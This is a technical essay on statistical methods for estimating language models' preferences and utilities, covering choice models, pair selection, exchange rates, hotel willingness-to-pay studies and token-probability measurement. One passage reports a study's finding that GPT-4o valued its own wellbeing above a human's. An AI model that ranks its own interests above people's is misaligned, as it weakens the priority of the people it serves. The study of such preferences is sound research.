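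Unanimous answers only loosely constrain the size of a utility gap. If the agent picks an option 20 times out of 20, its true choice probability could be as low as 0.86, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1 standard deviations, or as high as 0.9999, which corresponds to 3.7. Suppose the researcher tests a task against only two offers, 10 points and 100 points, and the agent always refuses the first and accepts the second. A mean utility of 50 with a standard deviation of 17 fits these answers well, and so does a mean of 40 with a standard deviation of 5. The cross-entropy is slightly lower for the smaller standard deviation, because it keeps falling as the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1. Without some limit on the parameters, the fitting program can keep shrinking variances or widening gaps while the fit hardly improves.

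Jee and Shaw (2026) faced a related problem in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* when they ranked films with a Bradley-Terry model, which has no variances for individual items. A film that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting strength. They added small artificial counts to the data to keep the estimates finite, so the distance between an undefeated film and the next one depends partly on the size of those counts.

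### Choosing which pairs to ask

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and collecting 20 answers for each pair would take about 2.5 million queries. Mazeika and colleagues use 2N·log₂N pairs for N outcomes by default, which for 500 outcomes is about 9,000 pairs, or 7% of them. Each outcome then appears in about 36 pairs on average.

The program chooses these pairs in rounds:

1. It starts with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, collects the answers and fits a first model.
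2. Among the pairs not yet asked, it looks for those whose fitted means are close together and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons so far.
3. It asks a random batch of these. If too few pairs qualify, it relaxes the limits and, if necessary, fills the batch with random pairs.
4. It adds the answers, refits the model and repeats.

Answers to close pairs carry the most information. Mazeika and colleagues report that this procedure is more accurate than random selection for the same number of queries. In an optional last step, the program fills in unasked pairs with its high-confidence predictions, then fits the model again. This can stabilize the estimates, but the added labels come from the fitted model, so they provide no new evidence that preferences are coherent.

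The rule also has weaknesses. It selects pairs by the gap between their means and ignores the variances, so it treats pairs with the same gap alike. But comparing the task, which has a standard deviation of 17, with an offer 15 points away would still give informative answers, while comparing two sums of money 15 points apart would give the same answer every time. The rule also selects few pairs of distant outcomes once a ranking has emerged, so a large distance on the scale is mostly the sum of many small estimated steps.

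Someone who reran the released code found that the fit sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000, although a model asked directly would be very unlikely to choose the smaller sum. Mantas Mazeika, the first author, replied in a public online discussion that noisy data will put some neighboring amounts in the wrong order, and that the order is mostly right when the program asks the model to compare every pair. He recalled that utilities from the reduced set of pairs had a correlation of between 90% and 97% with those from the full set. That is enough for a broad ranking, but less reassuring for measuring the distance between two particular outcomes.

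Jee and Shaw's version of adaptive selection also gives more comparisons to films that do well early. After a first phase that aims for at least 15 comparisons per film, their program matches films of similar strength and then concentrates on the top quarter of the ranking. They repeated the procedure five times for each language model, and the average rank correlation between runs was between 0.83 and 0.93, so early luck did not determine the result. Mazeika and colleagues favor outcomes that have had few comparisons, which spreads the comparisons more evenly.

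### Coherence in 23 models

The main experiments cover 500 outcomes and 23 language models, 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary. The outcomes range from receiving $10 or a horse to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Mazeika and colleagues rank the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and call this "scale", although it measures capability rather than the number of parameters.

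The paper tests for circular preferences by drawing three outcomes at random and computing the probability that a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, or the reverse. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of such triples. The paper reports that the probability drops below 1% for the largest models. GPT-4o's seems to be higher, since the conference version gives its logarithm as −1.61, which means about 2.5% if the logarithm is base 10 and more if it is natural. Either value is well below the paper's own figure for random answers.

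Held-out accuracy rises with the MMLU score, with a correlation of 75.6%. GPT-4o's held-out accuracy is 92.0%. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted the model to simulated answers from a respondent who picks "A" or "B" with equal probability, and the fitted utilities predicted 50.3% of the held-out pairs. GPT-4o gave its more frequent answer to a pair 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 58.7% for the random respondent. The random respondent's average exceeds 50% only because 20 random answers rarely split evenly.

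These results show that GPT-4o does not answer such questions at random, but what they imply about its values is less certain. Held-out accuracy depends on the outcomes as well as on the language model, and a list that contains both a kayak and a devastating asteroid includes many easy pairs. Jee and Shaw's 200 films are more alike, and the strengths fitted to them predicted between 68.9% and 83.0% of held-out comparisons across eight language models. These lower figures cannot be attributed to the films alone, because Jee and Shaw also used different language models, temperature 0 and a simpler choice model, but they show why 92% is hard to interpret without knowing which outcomes were compared.

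The fit may improve with capability because value systems emerge as models grow, as Mazeika and colleagues conclude, or because weaker models misread the outcomes or the instructions, which would produce a poor fit whatever they valued. The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a network's internal activations. The probes predicted the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the activations that its description produces. The predicted utilities matched the smallest models' choices little better than chance, but for the larger models they were nearly as accurate as the directly fitted utilities. The larger networks therefore contain information about the ranking before they process a comparison, though a probe alone cannot show that they use it to choose.

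The fitted utilities of different models also become more similar as capability rises, which would be unlikely if the utilities were noise. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data causes this convergence. Overlapping data could also have this effect if the models were reproducing opinions common in that text.

Cycle rates and held-out accuracy depend only on the direction of each preference. Stretching the utility scale without reordering the outcomes changes neither measure, so neither can confirm the distances between utilities. A test with lotteries does depend on those distances. If a lottery gives even chances of $100 and nothing, its utility should lie halfway between the utilities of the two prizes. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utilities of lotteries from choices and compared them with these averages. The mean error shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation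 of −87.4%. This is better evidence for a meaningful scale than accuracy is, although it does not establish that any model meets the condition exactly.

Other researchers have applied the method to narrower subjects. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) wrote 144 classroom scenarios based on principles that a panel of education experts had rated, then asked GPT-5.1 about all 10,296 pairs, collecting five answers in each order. Only 0.22% of the sampled triples formed cycles, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of the observed preferences. Autenrieth doesn't mention held-out pairs when describing the analysis, so the 92.79% may measure fit to the same data used to estimate the utilities. Autenrieth also wrote a third of the scenarios to contradict one of the principles, which makes some comparisons easy.

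A programming tutorial, *Extracting Utility Functions from LLMs*, adapts the approach to 200 lotteries but collects only one answer per pair, coded as 0 or 1, without swapping the order. With about 16,000 pairs, each lottery is still compared with about 160 others, so the noise in its utility can be estimated from how inconsistently the model chooses between it and lotteries of similar utility. Repeating the same question is therefore not strictly necessary if there are enough different ones, but asking about each pair in only one order leaves any tendency to favor the first option in the data.

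### From utilities to exchange rates

The most disputed results of *Utility Engineering* are its exchange rates between goods such as human lives in different countries. The calculation adds a second fit to the first. Each outcome is now a quantity of some good, "N units of X", and the Thurstonian model estimates its mean utility as before. For each good, Mazeika and colleagues then fit the curve

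U(N) = a·ln N + b

through the estimated means. The logarithm implies that doubling a quantity always adds the same amount of utility. If the mean squared error of the curve is above 0.05, they exclude the good.

An exchange rate is the ratio of the quantities at which two fitted curves give the same utility. Suppose the invented agent can also earn coupons, and the fitted curves are 0.5·ln N − 1 for points and 0.5·ln N − 2.15 for coupons. One point has a utility of −1. For coupons to reach −1, ln N must be 1.15/0.5, or 2.3, so N is about 10. The analyst would report that the agent trades ten coupons for one point.

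Small errors in utility become large errors in the rate because the calculation ends with an exponential. An error of 0.2 in the height of the coupon curve changes the rate by a factor of about 1.5. In addition, a single rate exists only if the two curves have the same slope. If the slope for coupons were 0.6 instead of 0.5, one point would be worth 6.8 coupons, but 100 points would be worth about 315, or 3.2 coupons each.

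Using this method, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They report a similar ratio between the lives of Christians and atheists, and found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They say the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly, and see this as a reason to infer values from many comparisons.

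### Whether the exchange rate describes a trade

GPT-4o read pairs of statements about people saved from terminal illness and chose the state of the world it preferred. It was not asked to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. Critics of the paper argue that the model was choosing between two pieces of news. The question leaves open whether the people in the other option will die, and news that people have been saved also implies that they were ill. A respondent who valued all lives equally could still prefer one piece of news because of what it suggests about the rest of the world.

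The critic who reran the released code tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by stating in each option that the people in the other option die. The preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker, which suggests that the original question had not already conveyed a trade. The test was informal, but it directly changed the wording in dispute.

Mazeika answered several of these points in the online discussion. He said that the team had designed the prompt to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline, and that "valuing lives from country X above country Y" was a fair description of the result. He said that adding that the people "would otherwise die" had barely changed the sizes of the utilities. He did not expect the same utilities if the prompt stated explicitly that the other group dies, because that describes different states of the world. He also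 defended the logarithmic curves, which fit closely for the goods that remain in the analysis. In response to the point that the questions are hypothetical, he argued that a person who professes hatred for people from some country is worrying even if nobody has seen that person harm them.

The curves' close fit shows that the logarithm summarizes the estimated utilities well, which answers the concern that the calculation distorts them. It doesn't show what GPT-4o would do if saving one group meant letting another die. The reply about different states of the world is reasonable, but it limits the claim. If the rate changes when the question spells out who dies, then "ten to one" describes answers to the original question, not a general willingness to trade lives. Mazeika conceded that the models have no single utility function and said that rates came much closer to one when models reasoned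 before answering.

Mazeika and colleagues list the unstated baseline as a limitation in the conference version. A model whose baseline already includes a cure for cancer may assign little utility to news of one, so they caution that utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable. The same problem can arise within one model if its baseline differs between countries.

They also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with translations, typing errors and alternative phrasings, and found that the utilities stayed highly correlated. But correlations over a wide range of outcomes are a poor test of an exchange rate. If every utility for American lives moved by 0.5 and the slope of the curves was 0.5, the exchange rate would change by a factor of 2.7, while the correlation over hundreds of outcomes might barely fall. The order in which GPT-4o ranks the outcomes is therefore better supported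 than any particular exchange rate.

Mazeika and colleagues did offer the models direct trades for money. In their experiment on patience, the models chose between $1,000 now and a larger or smaller sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the choices at each delay and read off the indifference point, as with the invented agent and its points. The same design would work for the disputed rate: researchers could state that only one group can be saved, vary the numbers and find where GPT-4o's choices split evenly.

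## The view that the noise is what the analyst left out

Econometricians usually attribute the noise to the analyst's ignorance. A commuter who drives on Monday and takes the bus on Tuesday may have had a good reason each day, and the choices would then look random only because the analyst recorded just fares and travel times. Mazeika and colleagues instead attribute the noise to the language model, whose valuation of an outcome varies from one answer to the next.

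According to a Nobel Prize (2018) background paper, psychologists treated individual choice as intrinsically probabilistic, while McFadden treated it as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about the person and the alternatives. TFResource's *Utility-based Choice Theory* states that analysts who fully understood how travelers decide could predict their choices without a random term.

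Train, in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, writes the choice as

y = h(x, ε),

where x stands for the factors that the researcher observes and ε for those she does not. Together they fully determine the choice. The probability of a choice, given x, is the probability that the unobserved factors take values that lead to it. If utility is a weighted sum of the observed factors plus ε, and ε follows a logistic distribution, the result is the binary logit.

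The mathematics is the same under both readings. McFadden (1976) points out in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that one person who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people who each have a different, fixed utility function and choose once.

Suppose the invented agent runs at temperature zero and always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A researcher writes 100 descriptions of similar tasks, and the offer at which the agent switches from the task to the points differs between descriptions. If these switching points follow a logistic distribution with center 50 and scale 10, the agent should take 60 points for about 73 of the 100 descriptions. The fitted curve is the same as before, with an indifference point of 50 and a noise scale of 10, although none of the answers involved chance.

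### Hotel rooms at temperature zero

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) used this reading to fit a logit to choices between hotel rooms. They took the room features from Masiero, Heo and Pan's 2015 survey of hotel guests in Hong Kong. Each room has a city or harbor view, is on the 10th, 18th or 26th floor, and costs between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night in steps of HK$400. It may also come with any combination of access to the hotel club, alcohol in the free minibar, a guest smartphone and free cancellation. The researchers randomly paired the 480 possible rooms into 240 menus, using each room once.

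The researchers tell the language model that it is an assistant to a user who relies on it for all decisions. They describe the two rooms as Scenario A and Scenario B and ask it to answer only "A" or "B". In the main experiments, the model answers each menu once at temperature zero, and a second run swaps the two rooms. The researchers argue that, in this setup, the random part of utility reflects "unobserved variation across different dilemmas" rather than variation between repeated answers to the same menu.

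Reusens and colleagues fit a multinomial logit, which is the binary logit when there are two options. The utility of a room is a weighted sum of its seven attributes, plus a constant for the label and a noise term. Studies of people often use a mixed logit, which lets the weights vary from person to person and estimates their distribution. They reject it because each fit covers one language model under one prompt configuration, so there is no population of choosers with different tastes. That is reasonable for a single prompt template. But they also describe the variability in the answers as sampling noise, and sampling can hardly be the source of that variability at temperature zero.

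The fit gives a price for each feature. Willingness to pay is the price increase that cancels the utility gained from the feature, so it equals the feature's weight divided by the weight on price, with the sign changed. The researchers standardized the attributes before fitting, so they also have to convert the weights back to their original units:

WTPₖ = −(βₖ/σₖ) / (β_price/σ_price),

where σ is the standard deviation of each attribute. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weight on club access is 9.94 and the weight on price is −13.25. The standard deviations are 0.5 for club access, which half the rooms have, and HK$566 for the price. Club access therefore adds 19.9 units of utility and each extra dollar subtracts 0.0234, which makes access worth about HK$849. The noise scale cancels out of this ratio, as it does for the risk aversion that Buchanan and Foster estimate.

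| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Alcohol in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The values are in Hong Kong dollars and come from the first run. For all three models, the values of club access and free cancellation are higher than the guests' values, and the value of the view is lower. The signs make economic sense, but some of the sizes are doubtful. Llama's values for club access and cancellation lie outside the range of trade-offs it was given, because no menu contained a price difference of more than HK$1,600.

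The table also covers only models that gave usable results. Reusens and colleagues tried four smaller ones (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Haiku) but left them out because they repeatedly showed poor fits, a tendency to choose the first option and, in some cases, an apparent preference for higher prices. The finding that larger models have interpretable values is therefore partly a result of selection.

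Information about the user changed the estimates much more than most rewordings did. When the prompt included three earlier choices in which the user had always taken the more expensive room, the estimated value of club access rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. Gemini's estimate reached HK$92,562 when the prompt described a business traveler whose company pays for everything. Such a traveler has little reason to care about price, and dividing by a price weight close to zero makes the estimate very large. The figure is better evidence that price barely affected Gemini's choices than that Gemini would spend that much on club access.

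### What a finite slope measures

When the prompt described a student traveling on a tight budget, Reusens and colleagues could not fit the logit to Gemini's answers. They report that Gemini consistently chose the cheapest room, so price predicted its choices perfectly.

Jee and Shaw's undefeated films caused the same problem. If some set of weights predicts every choice, doubling all the weights improves the fit, so the best fit would need infinite weights or, equivalently, a noise scale of zero.

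If the weighted sum fully determined the choices at temperature zero, the weights would grow without limit in this way. Finite weights mean no single set of weights can account for every choice. The slope therefore measures how badly the formula fits.

Dividing the standard deviation of the price by its weight gives a noise scale of about HK$480 for Llama, HK$180 for GPT-4o and HK$43 for Gemini. If two rooms differ only in price, by HK$400, Llama's fitted curve gives the cheaper room a probability of 0.70, setting aside any preference for a label. The 0.70 expresses how far the analyst should trust the formula for a menu of this kind. It is not the share of repetitions in which Llama would choose the cheaper room, because at temperature zero Llama should give the same answer every time, apart from small numerical variations in the service that runs it.

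The three fits rank in the same order by explanatory power. Reusens and colleagues report McFadden's pseudo-R², one minus the ratio of the fitted model's log-likelihood to that of a model with only a constant. It averages 0.63 for Llama, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini over the two runs. If a language model chooses "A" and "B" about equally often, these values mean that the fitted model typically assigns a probability of 0.77, 0.87 or 0.95, respectively, to the room the language model chose.

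In the usual account, unobserved factors are things a commuter knows and the analyst does not, but in this experiment the analyst wrote the entire prompt. Within one run, the prompts differ only in the listed attributes and in which room comes first. What the analyst left out must therefore be mostly the shape of the function h. Under the weighted sum, for instance, an extra HK$400 matters equally at HK$1,600 and at HK$2,800, and free cancellation is worth the same with or without club access. Researchers could test this explanation by adding terms for these effects and checking whether the noise scale falls, ideally on menus left out of the fit.

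This view also casts doubt on the assumption that the errors are independent, which Reusens and colleagues call "critical but reasonable". If cancellation affects a language model's choices more when rooms are expensive and the formula omits this, the error depends on cancellation and price and recurs in every menu with a similar combination of the two. *Dissecting the random component of utility* reviews extensive research on human choices and concludes that the random part is unlikely to be independent of the systematic part or to have constant variance.

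A slope from such an experiment cannot be compared with one from repeated sampling of a single prompt. The invented agent shows how much the noise scale depends on the design:

| Answers collected at each offer | Source of the noise | Noise scale | Share taking 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical description, sampled 100 times at temperature 1 | The decoder's random draws | 10 | 0.73 |
| 100 descriptions, one answer each at temperature 0 | Differences between descriptions | 10 | 0.73 |
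| The same answers, with the length of the task in the formula | Remaining differences | About 5 | 0.88 for a task of average length |
| 100 descriptions, one answer each at temperature 1 | Both | About 15 | 0.66 |

The third row shows the case where task length explains three quarters of the variance in the switching points. Adding task length to the formula halves the noise scale, although the agent and its answers have not changed. The agent is indifferent at 50 points in every row, so indifference points are easier to compare between such designs than slopes are.

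The first two rows agree only because the example gives both kinds of noise the same scale. If all the agent's token-score gaps doubled, its sampled answers would become more consistent and the noise scale in the first row would fall to 5. Its answers at temperature zero would not change, so the second row would stay the same.

In the 1976 survey, McFadden suggests that random preferences within each person may be the sounder assumption about behavior, and asks how much of the variance would then lie within individuals and how much between them. This is hard to measure in people because they remember the question when it is repeated. With a language model, a researcher can repeat the same prompt in a fresh context, then compare the variation between repetitions with the variation between prompts.

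### Omissions that do not look like noise

Left-out factors behave like harmless noise only if they are unrelated to the attributes in the formula. Charles Manski, who published *The structure of random utility models* in 1977, has since described a case from transport research where they are related. Researchers often predict travel times from a model of the road network, which cannot reproduce each commuter's circumstances or expectations. Manski warns that a choice model built on wrong predictions generally gives inconsistent estimates, which do not approach the true values as the data grow.

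A feature of the prompt that never varies can distort the estimates without showing up in the errors. The hotel prompts always included an explanation that the club serves breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues cut this explanation, the value of club access for Llama fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. When they added boats, famous people and sunsets to the description of the harbor view, the value of the view almost doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two models.

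Some of this may be sensible, since a club known to serve breakfast is worth more than one with no description. But no number of menus with the original wording could have shown how much of the HK$1,874 depended on the explanation.

### Standard errors for menus and wordings

Repeating a prompt reduces the uncertainty about that prompt only. Suppose a researcher offers the invented agent 60 points at temperature 1, using J descriptions of the task and collecting n answers for each. The variance of the average share is

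B/J + W/(Jn),

where B is the variance of the choice probability between descriptions and W is the average variance of a single answer within a description. In the last row of the table above, B is 0.073 and W is 0.151. A thousand answers can then be worth very different amounts:

| Descriptions | Answers per description | Standard error if all answers were independent | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
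| 1 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.015 | 0.086 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

With 10 descriptions, the usual formula understates the standard error by a factor of almost six. Collecting ten times as many answers to the same 10 descriptions would barely reduce the true standard error, because B/J would stay the same. At temperature zero, repetitions add no information, but ten copies of each answer would still shrink the usual formula's standard error by a factor of 3.2.

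Clustered standard errors correct for this in a fitted logit. The program multiplies the difference between each answer and its predicted probability by the attributes, then sums the results within each cluster before squaring them. Errors in the same direction within a cluster therefore accumulate instead of counting as separate evidence.

In the hotel experiment, each menu should form one cluster that includes both orders of its two rooms. This matters for a robustness check in which Reusens and colleagues ran the 240 menus ten times at temperature 0.7, giving 2,400 answers for each order but still only 240 menus. They fitted one logit to all the answers for each order and found values similar to those at temperature zero. Their paper does not mention clustering.

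The main fits have one answer per menu, so repetition does not distort their standard errors, but those errors reflect only one wording and one order of the rooms. GPT-4o's value for the harbor view was HK$116 in the first run, where the view's weight was not statistically significant, and HK$365 with the rooms swapped, where it was significant at the 1% level. Reusens and colleagues also tried three paraphrases of the room descriptions. Gemini's values stayed fairly close, GPT-4o's varied more, and Llama's varied so much that some features had negative values under some wordings.

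An analyst who wants to generalize beyond one wording should therefore cluster standard errors by wording as well as by menu. This needs more wordings than most experiments have, since clustered standard errors are unreliable with few clusters. Another option is a mixed logit whose weights vary between wordings as they would between people. With only four wordings, it is safer to report each wording's estimate and the spread.

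## Whether token probabilities and sampled answers agree

If a service returns token probabilities, a researcher can read a choice probability from one call instead of estimating it from repeated answers. This removes the sampling error term, W/(Jn), from the variance formula in the previous section and leaves B/J, the term for variation between descriptions. The method works only if the token probability equals the long-run share of sampled answers that pick the option.

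### From label tokens to a choice probability

Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of every token that matches a label, ignoring spaces and capitalization. In Llama 3.1, seven tokens match "A" and eight match "B". *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) does the same for whole words, adding the probabilities of "red" and "Red" with and without a leading space.

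Suppose the invented agent answers "A" for the task and "B" for 60 points, with these probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "B" with a leading space | 0.50 |
| "B" without a space | 0.16 |
| "A" with a leading space | 0.23 |
| "A" without a space | 0.01 |
| Anything else | 0.10 |

Adding the probabilities of each answer's token variants gives 0.66 for "B" and 0.24 for "A". Dividing by their total of 0.90 gives a choice probability of 0.73 for the points. Using only the tokens with a leading space would give 0.68, and using only those without would give 0.94. If the log-odds were off by the same amount at every offer, the estimated indifference point would be 52 points in the first case and 32 in the second, instead of 50.

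Ignoring capitalization is also risky, because "a" with a leading space is the English article. The risk is small after "I choose Option", but a reply that begins "I choose" could easily continue with the article.

Dividing by 0.90 is called renormalization. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines a model's confidence both with renormalization (0.73 here) and without it (0.66). Dropping sampled answers that name neither label has the same effect as renormalizing if every answer is a single token. The restricted method in *Survey Response Generation* (2025), which allows the model to output only tokens from the listed options, also has this effect.

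When the vocabulary splits numbers into digits, the probability of a numerical answer has to be calculated from several tokens. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) calculates the probability of "23" as the probability of "2" times the probability of "3" given "2". It counts "2" as an answer only if the next token ends the text, because the probability of "2" as the first token also includes the probability of "20" and "23".

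### When the two measures must match

When the answer is a single token, the decoder samples it from the same distribution that the researcher reads. The fraction of samples that give a particular answer therefore approaches that answer's token probability as the number of samples grows, provided that the temperature is the same and the decoder can draw any token. A persistent difference would mean that the service handles the two requests differently.

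Many services let the user set a top-p threshold, which limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds p. Buchanan and Foster set it to 1, which keeps the whole vocabulary. With a threshold of 0.9, the invented agent would never choose the task at offers above 72 points, because the probability of "points" alone would exceed the threshold, and at offers below 28 it would never choose the points. If offers ran from 10 to 90 in steps of 10, a logit fitted to a large sample would give a noise scale of 8.3 points instead of 10. The indifference point would stay at 50, because the threshold affects high and low offers equally.

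### When the first token is not the answer

Many language models begin their replies with a phrase such as "My answer is", even when the prompt asks for a letter. The first token is then "My", and the probabilities of "A" and "B" at that position describe only the rare replies that start with one of those letters.

Suppose the agent opens 90% of its replies with a phrase and chooses the points in 75% of those. It opens the other 10% with a letter and chooses the points in 55% of those. The overall choice probability is 0.73, but renormalizing the label probabilities at the first token gives 0.55. If the log-odds were off by the same amount at every offer, the estimated indifference point would be 58 points. The renormalized probabilities don't reveal this problem, because they add up to 1 however small the label probabilities were before. Researchers should report the labels' total probability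 before renormalization alongside the choice probability.

*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with written answers on multiple-choice questions and concluded that the first token "heavily misrepresents the text output" of models trained to follow instructions. First-token answers were also more sensitive to the prompt format and more biased towards particular options. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were more robust to changes in the question where the two disagreed. Mistral was the only model it tested whose first tokens matched its written answers, and for Mistral the two were about equally robust.

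These results come from older models, but newer models can also have very predictable openings. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 (31B) gives its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 on a set of mathematics problems. Forcing the model to begin with a less likely token hardly changed how often it solved them. The high probability therefore reflected how the model starts its answers and revealed little about the solution.

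A prompt can lead a model to give its answer in the first token. The portfolio experiment uses the fixed opening "I choose Option" for this. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) instead puts simple arithmetic questions, each already answered with a single letter, before each survey question. Neither method is guaranteed to work. Even with the fixed opening, Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two labels. Buchanan and Foster note that some models add formatting characters, such as an asterisk, before a letter, so this probability does not necessarily represent refusals.

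### Which services return token probabilities

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse and read the answers from the first token. They collected the data between January and April 2026, with reasoning switched off. They left out Anthropic's Claude because it returned no token probabilities.

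| Model | Most likely tokens collected | Average probability of the two labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0.9999 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5 | 0.9999 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 | 0.9999 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 0.989 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, run locally | All | 0.984 |

The labels account for nearly all the probability, so renormalization changes little in this experiment. Asking for "only a number" in the prompt evidently worked for these models.

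Buchanan and Foster write that OpenAI's interface exposes no token probabilities, but Wasson and colleagues obtained them for GPT-5.2. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that OpenAI returned the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, one of the models that Buchanan and Foster sampled repeatedly. The paper lists Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 as offering no such access. Access differs between models from the same company and changes over time, so sending a trial request is safer than relying on a published list.

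A list of the five most likely tokens can omit the less likely label. If the fifth token has a probability of 0.0004, each missing variant of that label has at most this probability. Recording the label's probability as zero makes the log-odds infinite, and dropping the menu discards the model's most decisive choices. It is better to request a longer list or treat the fifth token's probability as an upper limit for each missing variant.

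### Averaging over reasoning traces

A reasoning model writes a trace, the text in which it works through the question, before it answers. As with any answer that follows other generated text, its choice probability is an average over all the traces it might write:

P(points) = Σᵣ P(r)·P(points | r),

where r is a trace and P(r) is its probability.

A trace that ends with "so the points are the better choice" almost determines the answer letter that follows. Suppose 73% of the agent's traces favor the points and 27% favor the task, and the answer token matches the trace's conclusion with probability 0.999. The overall probability of choosing the points is still 0.73, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.0. But the log-odds computed from the answer token after any one trace are either 6.9 or −6.9. Treating either value as a utility difference would greatly overstate how strongly the agent prefers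 one option.

The researcher has to average the choice probabilities over traces and then take the log-odds. Averaging the log-odds directly does not solve the problem. Here that average is 3.2, which corresponds to a choice probability of 0.96.

When the traces are this decisive, even a correct average of the token probabilities is barely more precise than counting the final answers. With R traces, the variance is 0.196/R for the average and 0.197/R for the count. Token probabilities help more when traces leave the choice open. If half of the traces gave the points a probability of 0.93 and the other half 0.53, the average would again be 0.73, but it would need only about a fifth as many traces as counting to reach the same precision. The spread of P(points | r) over a few dozen traces shows which case applies. This spread also depends on the temperature, which affects both the trace and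 the answer.

Buchanan and Foster interpret a higher estimated scale κ as more deterministic choice. When they let four models explain their reasoning, κ rose in all of them, almost fivefold in Llama 3.1 (8B) but only 4% in Gemma 2. This fits the idea that the written reasoning largely determines the answer, although the small rise in Gemma 2 suggests that the effect varies between models.

### What twenty answers can measure

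The standard error of a choice share from n independent answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 20 answers and a true probability of 0.5, this is 0.11. The error in the share shrinks as the probability approaches 1, but the log-odds become harder to estimate:

| True choice probability | Standard error of the share, 20 answers | Chance that all 20 pick the likelier option | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.1 in the log-odds |
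|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.11 | Almost zero | 400 |
| 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.2% | 510 |
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 12% | 1,100 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 82% | 10,100 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 | 98% | 100,100 |

For the agent, an error of 0.1 in the log-odds corresponds to 1 point. Twenty sampled answers usually cannot distinguish a probability of 0.99 from 0.999, but token probabilities can in one call. For this reason, Buchanan and Foster used one query per menu in most of their consistency tests for Google's model, which returned token probabilities. They used 20 to 50 queries per menu for the models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

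Fitting a curve pools answers from many menus, so each menu needs fewer answers than the last column suggests. In the portfolio experiment, 20 answers to each of 800 prompts gave 16,000 answers for estimating three coefficients.

### When unanimous answers break the fit

Suppose a researcher offers the agent 30 and 70 points, 20 times each, and it always takes the task at 30 and the points at 70. With the curve centered at 50, a slope of 0.1 per point gives a log-likelihood of −5.1. Doubling the slope raises it to −0.73, and doubling it again raises it to −0.013. A steeper slope always fits better, so the estimate diverges, as the weights did for Gemini's hotel choices on a tight budget. Statisticians call this separation. The fitting program eventually stops at a large slope that depends on its stopping rule. The indifference point is also undetermined, since a step anywhere between 30 and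 70 would fit equally well.

Adding an offer of 50 points that gets mixed answers fixes the indifference point at 50, but the slope still diverges. Divergence is more common when the agent is more consistent. With a noise scale of 3 points instead of 10, the answers would be unanimous at each of the 30- and 70-point offers 95% of the time.

Pairwise comparisons have a similar condition. *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2018) draws an arrow between two items whenever someone has chosen one over the other. A unique best fit exists only if you can get from any item to any other by following the arrows. Jee and Shaw's undefeated films violate this condition, and so do two groups of items when every comparison between them favors the same group.

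Resampling the data to obtain standard errors can leave no finite estimate, even when the original data give one. Ragain and colleagues describe two football conferences connected by just two games, each won by a different conference. A finite estimate requires both games, but a random resample of a large dataset omits at least one of them about 60% of the time.

The usual remedy is to penalize extreme coefficients. David Firth's 1993 method adds a term to the log-likelihood equal to half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. This term falls without limit as the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1. With only two offers, the method is equivalent to adding half an answer to each option at each offer. The agent's 20 unanimous answers at 70 points then count as 20.5 against 0.5, which gives log-odds of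 3.7 and a noise scale of 5.4 points.

With 100 unanimous answers at each offer, the same method gives a noise scale of 3.8. The agent's behavior at the two offers is identical in both cases, so the difference comes only from the sample size and the penalty. A Bayesian fit with a prior on the slope also gives a finite estimate that depends partly on the prior. When the answers are unanimous, an upper limit for the noise scale is more informative than a single value.

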